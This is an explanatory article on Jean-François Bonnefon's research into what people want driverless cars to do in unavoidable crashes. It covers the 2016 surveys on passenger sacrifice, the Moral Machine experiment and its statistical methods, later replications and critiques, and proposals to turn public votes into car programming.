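# Jean-François Bonnefon on the Moral Machine and the psychology of machine ethics

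## Bonnefon and the 2016 surveys on cars that sacrifice their passengers

Jean-François Bonnefon is a cognitive psychologist who studies what people want machines to do when a decision will harm someone. He is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research agency, and works at the Toulouse School of Economics. He first studied human reasoning. He took his doctorate at the University of Toulouse in 2003 and spent part of his early career in a computer science institute, and the books he wrote or edited before 2019 are about reasoning and moral inference. His book on driverless cars, *The Car That Knew Too Much*, appeared in French in 2019 and in English in 2021. He also chaired the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility in 2019 and 2020. He has done much of his work on machines with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and the psychologist Azim Shariff,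 including the Moral Machine, a website that gathered judgements about driverless-car crashes from millions of people. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews the wider field.

### A rule written before the crash

The crashes in these studies are based on a puzzle that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A tram is out of control, and its driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Philosophers use this puzzle, known as the trolley problem, to distinguish two ways of judging an act. A utilitarian judges by the outcome and steers towards the one man. A deontologist asks whether the act follows moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and may refuse to turn the tram on someone who was in no danger.

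Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) observe in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* that a human driver facing a crash has a split second to react, whereas engineers can decide a driverless car's response in advance and copy it, along with any bias it contains, into many vehicles. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a short paper in *Science*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argued that the program must contain some rule for such a crash even if the crash never happens. Engineers can't avoid the choice by leaving it out of the program, since a car that simply brakes and stays in its lane is also following a rule.

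Their paper compares utilitarian cars, which minimise deaths even if that means killing their own passengers, with self-protective cars, which protect their passengers above all else.

### The six surveys

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 1,928 U.S. residents for six online surveys through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them 25 cents. Each survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded those who got it wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample.

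Of the 182 people in study 1, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 69 to 82). All participants then rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would program cars this way, with 67% expecting utilitarian programming and a median rating of 70. Participants therefore expected cars to be less utilitarian than they thought moral, whereas science fiction often portrays machines as too willing to trade lives.

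Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, was strong at five, and reached about the level found in study 1. Counting lives gives no reason to favor one passenger over one pedestrian, or the reverse, so the low figure suggests that something else influences people when the numbers are equal, perhaps loyalty to the passenger or a dislike of swerving.

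In study 3, participants approved of the sacrifice more than they wanted to buy a car that would make it. The 259 participants imagined themselves in the car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Imagining a relative in the car lowered the moral rating of the sacrifice, but the rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with an interval of 54 to 66. The median likelihood of buying a utilitarian car that would kill the respondent and the relative was only 19 out of 100. For a self-protective car that would run over ten or twenty pedestrians instead, it was 50, which is still only the midpoint. The contrast was sharpest with a family member in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the results for people who imagined riding alone as a slight preference for the utilitarian car, and adds that average occupancy is well below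 1.5 people per car. If that interpretation is right, the dilemma is weakest when people ride alone, which is the most common kind of trip.

In Study 4, 267 people each divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, according to how moral the algorithms were, how comfortable they would be with them in other people's cars, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used them. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for the respondent's own. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures, so people were willing to buy a car that would sacrifice one person to save more, as long as that person wasn't the passenger.

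The last two surveys asked about laws requiring such sacrifices. In study 5 (376 people), either a human driver could sacrifice themselves or an algorithm could sacrifice its passenger to save one or ten pedestrians. Respondents thought the sacrifice about equally moral in both cases (median 70). They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint throughout. Even for an algorithm saving ten people, the interval was only 33 to 46. Study 6 (393 people) asked about buying a car under such a law. The median likelihood was 21 with the law and 59 without it. This comparison doesn't separate dislike of a car that might kill its passenger from dislike of a government that requires such cars.

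### From free-riding to delay

Together the answers describe a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be best off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a country of ten million people, everyone rides in driverless cars and walks near them equally often. Ten times a year, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car is utilitarian, ten people die each year and everyone's risk is one in a million. If every car is self-protective, a hundred people die and the risk is one in 100,000. Everyone therefore has reason to prefer that all cars be utilitarian. But a resident who switches from a utilitarian car to a self-protective one escapes the one-in-a-million risk as a passenger without increasing their risk as a pedestrian, which depends on other people's cars. Every resident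 has the same incentive to switch, and if they all do, everyone's risk rises to one in 100,000.

The usual solution to free-riding is a rule that binds everybody. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination before school, which some parents resist because they would rather avoid a small perceived risk to their own child than reduce the risk to others. They saw two obstacles to such a rule for cars. Most respondents disapproved of it, and, more seriously, many might refuse to buy a car that obeyed it. Driverless cars could prevent most crashes (the paper cites an estimate of up to 90%) however engineers program them for rare dilemmas, so a rule that delays their adoption could kill more people than it saves.

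Suppose human drivers in the invented country kill 2,000 people a year, self-protective driverless cars would cut that to 500, and utilitarian ones to 410. A law requires utilitarian cars, and wary buyers delay the whole changeover by *D* years. Over *T* years, the law saves 90 × (*T* − *D*) lives, but the delay causes 1,500 × *D* additional deaths. Over twenty years, the two numbers are equal if the delay is just under fourteen months. With a five-year delay, the law would save 1,350 people, but 7,500 more would die during the delay.

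The conclusion depends on the ratio of 90 to 1,500 and on the length of the delay, and the surveys measured neither. A fall from 59 to 21 on a slider can't be converted into months of delay. The rarer these crashes are, the fewer lives a utilitarian rule can save, which strengthens the case against imposing it. But rarity also gives a sensible buyer less reason to mind the rule, and so less reason to put off buying. Bonnefon and colleagues expected emotion to outweigh this reasoning, with a few vivid cases influencing decisions far more than their frequency would justify, which is plausible but remains a forecast about buyers.

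### How much weight the answers can bear

All the purchase figures are stated preferences, meaning that people reported what they would choose in a hypothetical case, without spending any money. Even two hypothetical measures can give different results. In *Willingness to Buy and/or Pay Disparity*, Yoo, Kumagai and colleagues surveyed more than 180,000 people in Japan about fully driverless cars and found that willingness to buy diverged from willingness to pay.

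The moral answers are also hypothetical, but evidence from other methods supports them. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual-reality car and had them choose whom to hit. In some trials, participants could save others by sacrificing their own virtual life. Participants mostly spared the larger number. Mayer and colleagues tested whether people claim to favour self-sacrifice only because it sounds noble. They used an indirect questioning technique, designed to make an unflattering answer safe to give, and found no sign that the wish to look good explained the result.

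The scenarios also treated every death as certain, whereas real software would have to work with probabilities. Bonnefon and colleagues described a car that could avoid a motorcycle by hitting a wall, which its passenger would be more likely to survive than the rider would be to survive a collision with the car. Their surveys give no guidance on such a case. They conceded that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the American public. They also warned that the gap in study 6 reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

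### Replications and later work

In *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), Morita and Managi reported a much larger repeat of study 3 in Japan, with 14,829 respondents who had at least a faint intention of buying a driverless car. The scenario was nearly the same: a car on a bridge could either hit ten pedestrians or plunge into the river. Respondents again leaned towards sacrifice as the moral course (mean 59.4 out of 100) and again preferred to buy the self-protective car, but only slightly (mean purchase likelihood 41.9, against 38.8 for the utilitarian car). The protective car was the favourite of 36.7% and the utilitarian car of 32.3%, while the rest rated them equally. These means combine people riding alone with people riding in company, so they are not strictly comparable with the American medians of 50 and 19.

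Individuals can be counted in the Japanese data, but not in the American averages. Among Japanese respondents who rated the sacrifice above the midpoint and preferred one car to the other, 3,952 chose the utilitarian car and 2,489 the self-protective one. The 2016 argument centres on people who praise the utilitarian car but buy the self-protective one, and in Japan they were a minority of this group.

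Morita and Managi also found that people who expected driverless cars to reduce accidents rated sacrifice as more moral, yet leaned further towards the self-protective car. This counts against a remedy Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan had proposed in 2017, which was to talk to buyers about the overall fall in risk. But the finding is a correlation from a model that explains less than 8% of the variation in answers, so it is weak evidence that safer cars would deepen the dilemma.

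Martin, Kusev and van Schaik challenged the 2016 surveys more directly in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They suspected that the wording had produced the gap by placing respondents only inside the car. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, participants split £50,000 between a utilitarian and a self-protective car. Those who read that they were the passenger put about £10,000 more on the self-protective car, while those who read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians put about £30,000 more on the utilitarian one. The second experiment gave much the same result. In the third, the reversal held for willingness to buy and to ride, whether or not the scene included a family member.

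Martin and colleagues concluded that carmakers could close the gap by reminding buyers that they are pedestrians too. The reversal is large, but it may not show which car people would buy for themselves. The cars that threaten buyers on foot are almost always other people's. Telling people that they could be either passenger or pedestrian therefore encourages them to choose a rule for all cars, and study 4 had already found that they like the utilitarian rule in other people's cars. The result is better evidence that people might accept a common rule presented impartially than that they would each buy a utilitarian car unprompted.

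Other experiments confirm how much point of view matters. When Mayer and colleagues assigned 325 people the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer, passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger at every ratio tested, from one pedestrian to ten. They still generally chose to sacrifice themselves once doing so saved many lives. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports the same effect of perspective across seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions, and more utilitarian answers when people had longer to think.

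The evidence so far suggests that people who hire a ride don't care less than owners about the car's rule for whom to save. *Will Customers' Understanding of the Trolley Dilemma Hinder Their Adoption of Robotaxi?*, a Chinese experiment from 2024, told half of its 299 respondents that all robotaxis would sacrifice passengers to save a much larger group, and the other half that all robotaxis would put passengers first.

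Intention to ride was 1.37 points higher on a seven-point scale in the second group. The researchers did not ask which rule was more moral, so they found a preference for self-protection but could not show a gap between that preference and moral judgment. In *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu asked 580 people about both. They were more willing to use the "selfish" vehicle but judged the two vehicles' decisions equally right, so their preference did not go against their moral judgment. The robotaxi researchers advised companies to keep their algorithms from the public. That would hide the conflict from customers, and it is hard to reconcile with the open discussion that Bonnefon and colleagues had called for.

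The strongest challenge to the delay argument comes from a recent study, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). It asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose between cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, legal liability, personalisation of the algorithm, and whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on choice, but a lower accident probability did, as did placing liability on manufacturers or software developers. The 2016 surveys focused on the sacrifice, whereas this study made it one of several things a buyer weighs, which is closer to how people shop. If the result holds elsewhere, a utilitarian mandate would delay adoption far less than a fall from 59 to 21 suggests. Opposing preferences among buyers could still average out to almost no effect, and men, city dwellers and people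 on lower incomes were more likely to prefer the car that protects its driver.

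## The Moral Machine website and its forty million choices

The 2016 surveys changed only one or two details of a crash at a time, such as the number of pedestrians or who was riding with the respondent. In a real crash, the people at risk could also differ in age, sex and whether they had crossed on a green light, and people in different countries might weigh these factors differently. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues set out to measure nine such preferences at once, worldwide. Bonnefon planned the study with Rahwan and Shariff, and Awad and Dsouza built the website.

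A handful of features, each with several values, combine into millions of possible crashes, and comparing countries requires enough participants in each country. Awad and colleagues concluded that no conventional survey could recruit such a sample, so they made an online game, translated it into nine languages besides English, and hoped it would spread by itself. The game opened in June 2016 and by December 2017 had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

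### One session

The user sees two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have just failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other, it swerves and kills a different group. The question above them is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the user answers by clicking on a picture. The choice is forced because the game has no button for treating both groups equally, an option that later studies added. The deaths and the identities of everyone on the road are certain.

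Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby in a stroller, a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the effects of the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The thirteenth is entirely random. The program matches the two groups closely. In a gender dilemma, a female doctor faces a male doctor, and in an age dilemma, a boy faces a man or an elderly man. In a number dilemma, one group has the same characters as the other plus extra ones.

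The website also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These three features multiply the 1.4 million combinations of characters by 18, which gives about 26 million dilemmas.

In one example from the paper, the car will kill a female doctor crossing on a red signal if it stays on course, and a male doctor crossing on a green one if it swerves. A user who spares the man might care about his sex, about the law or about not swerving. One answer can't show which of these mattered, but other dilemmas combine the three features differently, so millions of answers can separate their effects.

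At the end of a session, users saw which characters they had spared most and how their choices compared with everyone else's, and they could share the result. Because seeing this may have changed how some users answered in later sessions, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis on first sessions only. They found the same preferences in the same order.

### From clicks to a number

The method for separating the features is conjoint analysis, which varies many features of two options at once and infers from people's choices how much each feature counts. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced the measure that the Moral Machine team used, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it, the AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one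 of its features changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the combinations of those other features. For age in the Moral Machine, it is the difference between two probabilities:

AMCE for age = P(users spare the younger group) − P(users spare the older group)

In the age dilemmas, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older group. Users had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

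The size of this effect depends on the program always pairing a younger group with an older one. If both groups had been the same age in half of the age dilemmas, users would have spared each group half the time in those. The overall rates would then have been about 62% for younger groups and 38% for older ones, and the AMCE would have fallen to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues expected that adding such dilemmas would halve the effects of five character features, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the effects of swerving, riding in the car and crossing legally. The ranking of the nine features therefore depends partly on how the program paired the groups.

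An AMCE also mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Imai (2020) goes through their example in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides. Five voters choose among a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mostly about party and rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two care mostly about gender and rank both women above both men. Given two candidates of the same party, three of the five voters prefer the man. But those three place men only one rank above women on average, while the other two place women two ranks above men. Across all five voters, that adds up to four ranks in favor of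 women and three in favor of men, so the AMCE for being a man is −1/15.

The age effect has the same ambiguity. Every user might have spared the younger group 74.5% of the time. The same figure would result if 49% of users always spared the young and the other 51% chose at random, in which case most users would have no preference about age. If everyone answers equally many dilemmas, only an AMCE above 0.5 guarantees, in this paired design, that most people lean the same way. The age effect falls just short of that, and the weaker effects fall far short. The smallest, 0.06 in favour of staying on course, could come from 6% of users who never let the car swerve and 94% who have no preference.

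Imai points out that critics and defenders of the AMCE agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether it is useful for studying elections. Its defenders value it because it measures how a candidate's feature changes the share of votes. For the Moral Machine, it measures the share of answers, which reasonably summarizes what users clicked. It is weaker support for Awad and colleagues' claim that there would be "strong public agreement" with programming cars to sacrifice the few for the many, because agreement depends on how many people would accept a rule.

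### What users chose

The nine preferences, from strongest to weakest, were these:

| Feature | Users tended to spare | rather than |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets |
| Number | the larger group | the smaller group |
| Age | the younger | the older |
| Law | pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally |
| Social status | executives | homeless people |
| Fitness | the fitter | the less fit |
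| Gender | women and girls | men and boys |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians | passengers |
| Intervention | those whom swerving would kill | those in the car's path |

Awad and colleagues called the first three possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, although in 2017 a German government commission had ruled out distinctions by age. The team also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters with an ordinary adult. Users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. Babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest, and the criminal was the only human to rank below the dog.

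Users' personal characteristics had little effect on their preferences. In an optional survey, 492,921 people gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. The most notable differences were that men favoured women slightly less than women did, and more religious users favoured humans over pets slightly more. When the researchers split users into two groups by each characteristic, both groups leaned the same way on all nine preferences. These comparisons are between averages, so they can't rule out large disagreements among people of the same age, sex or faith.

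### Three groups of countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine AMCEs for each. They then standardised the scores, so that each one records how far a country stands above or below the average country. Their clustering method starts with every country as its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose union adds the least variation. Near the end of this process three large groups remained:

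- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, plus France and a number of territories with French influence.

Users in the Eastern group had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than users elsewhere, and those in the Southern group had a stronger one. The same was true of the preference for high-status characters. Southern users also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were similar in all three groups. The scores compare countries with one another, so a low Eastern score on age doesn't mean that users there preferred to spare the old.

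Language doesn't explain the grouping, because much the same clusters appeared among users who had looked only at the pictures. To test the result against outside evidence, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard map of the world's cultures. The match was incomplete but far better than when the researchers assigned countries at random, with about 59% of countries belonging to the most common region in their cluster.

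Some of the misfits may be noise. A country with 100 users who each finish one session supplies only 200 choices about gender, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Standardising the scores also gives a weak preference, such as gender, as much influence on the clusters as a strong one. The clusters are therefore more reliable for broad regions than for any one small country.

Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with published measures of each country's culture, wealth and institutions. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the countries fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

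| Country measure | Moral Machine result | Rank correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing those of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
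| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from American answers | 0.49 | 72 |

The researchers suggested that respect for older people in collectivist cultures might weaken the preference for sparing the young. They also suggested that people in countries with weak institutions may judge jaywalkers less harshly because they see rules broken more often. The differences can be modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing those who cross legally. Awad and colleagues did not claim to have found the causes, and correlations between countries can't show why any individual chose as they did.

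### Who played

Users of the Moral Machine selected themselves. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Having so many users doesn't correct this bias. The standard error of the age effect is only 0.0008, but it measures chance variation among the kind of people who visited the site, not how they differ from people who didn't. The worldwide averages also depend on where visitors lived, and one country accounted for 448,125 of them, about a fifth of the total.

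The researchers' most direct answer was post-stratification, which reweights a sample to match the population. They sorted American survey-takers into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each cell by its share of U.S. census data. Twenty cells had no survey-takers, but they covered less than 4% of the census records. Of the nine preferences, only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed direction or order after reweighting.

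This largely rules out the possibility that the main American results simply reflect the large number of young, educated men who took part. It doesn't address whether a retired woman who seeks out a game about self-driving car crashes thinks differently from one who doesn't. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that treating the two as alike is a strong assumption, and they ran the analysis only for the United States.

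Their other main argument was that random or badly distorted data would not have reproduced known cultural regions or correlated with inequality and the rule of law. This is good evidence that the answers contain real information about differences between countries, but weaker evidence that each country's figures are accurate. If users everywhere favoured the young by 0.1 more than other people in their country did, the countries would keep the same order and form the same clusters, but every national figure would be wrong. Differences between countries in who took part could even create a correlation. The researchers themselves suggested that the link with inequality may arise because high-status people are overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. If so, the sampling problem produced one of the patterns used to defend the data.

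Awad and colleagues also argued that their users resemble the likely first buyers of driverless cars. That may be true, but the pedestrians in the dilemmas include everyone else. The researchers told policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

Bonnefon and his colleagues were right that testing nine features on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible. The website's scale was necessary for comparing countries, but much less so for finding out what people in one country think. In a single country, a thousand people playing one session each would make 2,000 choices about age, enough to estimate the effect of age to within about 0.05.

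### Later uses of the data

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine with new samples from the United States and Denmark. The studies began with the simplest dilemma, added complications such as pedestrians who break social norms, and ended with a controlled laboratory experiment. This design is better suited to finding out what changes people's answers than to estimating what a whole country prefers. Both countries belong to the Western cluster, so the studies can't test the Eastern and Southern patterns.

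Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, studied individual users' answers, which the averages conceal. They took 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and scored each on six principles, including saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life and protecting pedestrians who cross legally. They then simulated a parliament of 100 delegates, gave each principle seats in proportion to its support among users, and had the delegates decide the dilemmas under different voting rules. A points system that let delegates abstain when their principle gave no answer did well on average, but results varied widely from dilemma to dilemma and depended heavily on how the researchers had turned each principle into a rule. To apply "save the most years of life", for instance, they had to assume that every child was 10, every adult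 35 and every senior 60.

Two recent papers use the data to study how to combine conflicting preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 moral weights to each country's answers and treats the country as a single voter. This gives Luxembourg as much weight as India and leaves out disagreement within each country. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes individuals separately, but it screens out bots and uses only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. A hundred responses is nearly eight full sessions, so these users are even more unusual than the millions who played once and left.

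## Are the public's answers reliable, and should they set the rules?

Users of the Moral Machine had to save one group and kill the other, so they could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice made people seem to favor discrimination more than they do. Bonnefon and his colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* with previously unpublished data.

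### The missing option

For their main study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They kept the 2,352 who passed three attention checks. About half had to choose which group cars should be programmed to save for each of eight features, such as men or women for gender. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. On gender, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose to treat men and women equally.

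When people could choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Without that option, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, which suggests that the difference came from the extra option rather than an unusual sample.

The "treat equally" option might have attracted people because its wording didn't mention killing. So in study 2, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed traffic law over people who broke it. In study 3, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and a car that also considered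 age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car. Someone who wanted children saved but disliked the use of status would also have chosen it, so the result doesn't show that people reject every personal feature.

In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, including Bonnefon, focused on the wording. They pointed out that one could equally describe the third option as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. They also noted that even the milder rewording in study 2 had cut the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

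Judging by the published percentages, this objection applies to some questions more than others. The share of people choosing equal treatment fell by only about five points on gender, and it can't have fallen by 16 points on fitness or status, since it would have had to start above 100%. The other five questions concerned age, traffic law, the number of people, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, and the large drops must have come on four of them. Wording may not explain all of those drops, because study 2 also recruited from a different group, American workers on Mechanical Turk.

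Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users who thought age irrelevant could have based their choices on another feature of the scenario. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. The results for gender support this argument. Gender had one of the weakest effects on the website, where users could consider other features. But when Bigman and Gray's question gave participants no other basis for choosing, 87.7% saved women. A forced choice can inflate a slight preference, but the strong age effect on the website is hard to explain as tie-breaking alone.

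Their new evidence came from an optional page at the end of the game, where users could set a slider for each of the nine features. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Final slider positions from 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position was equality for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. Social status was the only feature on which users' sliders clearly disagreed with their dilemma choices. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

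Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, based on the 13 forced choices they had just made, so a user who left it alone repeated those earlier choices. Awad and colleagues tried to address this by also analysing only the people who had moved a given slider, but a starting point can influence even people who move away from it, and some may have wanted to look consistent. Still, the starting point didn't stop users from choosing equality on status, which makes their continued preference for the young more informative.

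| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Equality, about 80% in study 1 |
| Traffic law | Save the law-abiding | Save the law-abiding | Equality in study 1, the law-abiding in study 2 |
| Status | Save high status | Equality | Equality |
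| Fitness | Save the fit, weakly | Equality | Equality |
| Gender | Save women, weakly | Equality | Equality |

The two teams' data agree on more than the exchange suggests. People want cars to save more lives and, when given the option, most want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. The data still differ on age. The slider responses come from self-selected users who had just played the game, while Bigman and Gray's samples are closer to the general population. Their study is therefore the better guide to what Americans and Britons would say about a rule, but a weaker guide to how they would react to a particular crash in which a child died.

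### Does a majority make a rule right?

Some critics object to using opinion as a test of ethics at all, so better surveys would not satisfy them. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, observes that scoring a program against the Moral Machine data measures how closely it matches average opinion, and that researchers then mistake this for a measure of how ethical it is. He adds that philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. They change the details of a case to try to find out which ones alter our intuitions, and why. Foot, for example, used her tram case to think about abortion.

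One could reply that there may be no moral facts to measure, and that public acceptance is then the best target available. LaCroix grants that the data would suit the purpose in that case, but answers that researchers often present their results as if they had measured more than public acceptance.

Other critics doubt the quality of the opinions. The philosopher Hubert Etienne complains that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions instead of reasoning about what was right, according to *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Rigley's (2022) summary of one of his papers. He thinks people should settle such questions by argument. In a talk on the same theme, Etienne called theories that turn individual preferences into collective decisions by computer a great danger for democracies. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), John Harris attacks the premise that one should discover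 public morality and program cars to match it. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) state in the title of a letter to *Nature* that the experiment "is no basis for policymaking".

I think these objections defeat the claim that a poll can prove a rule right.

These objections are weaker against treating public opinion as one consideration among several, because a government has to justify its rules to citizens who disagree about ethics, and it can do that better if it knows what they believe.

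### Turning votes into a program

Three of the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, went further than informing policymakers. They worked with other computer scientists, but not Bonnefon, to build a system that would choose for the car. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. The researchers intended it only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law doesn't specify what the car should do.

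The system first learns a set of weights for each voter, one for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether it is crossing legally. Multiplying an outcome's features by these weights and adding up the results gives the outcome a score. The model then predicts the voter's choice between outcomes *x* and *z*:

P(voter chooses *x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

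Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 84%. A car has no time to run a million models during a crash, so the system averages everyone's weights beforehand, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within their model, this outcome would also win under many common voting rules.

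With two possible outcomes, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This tests only the averaging shortcut, not whether the individual models capture what their voters believe. Each user supplied only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights to learn. In a simulation with ten features, the collective decision was right 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out over many voters, which may happen with random error but not with a bias that most voters share.

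The method looks more convincing in a project some of the same researchers carried out with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had a stake in the result, judged who should receive donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

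Averaging also treats minorities badly, even when the data are perfect. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagined two groups, each with uniform views, and drew each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's, and the minority's share of disputed decisions is

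angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

The more a minority disagrees with the majority, the less influence it has. A minority of 30% whose views are at a right angle to the majority's wins about 26% of disputes, but only about 13% if the angle widens to 150 degrees. If groups can misreport their views, the majority can pull the average in any direction, and whenever both groups settle on stable reports, the majority wins every dispute.

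Letting a randomly drawn person's preferences decide would give the minority its proportional share of influence and remove people's reason to lie about their preferences, but it would leave each decision to chance. Another approach is to share influence across a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such voting rules on the Moral Machine data, using a model of each country as a voter, and cautions that the results don't show such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

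### From one crash to a policy

Someone who would swerve to save a baby rather than an old man may not want every car to do the same. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the game hides this difference between one person's choice and a rule for every car, because an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". If all cars favoured the young, Jaques suggests, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that sacrificed jaywalkers to save other people would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence.

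The car park example exaggerates the danger to old people. Cars would rarely have to choose between a child and an old person, so old people could go on shopping at slightly greater risk. But the rule would still put them at that extra risk because of their age, and this complaint about fairness doesn't depend on how often crashes happen.

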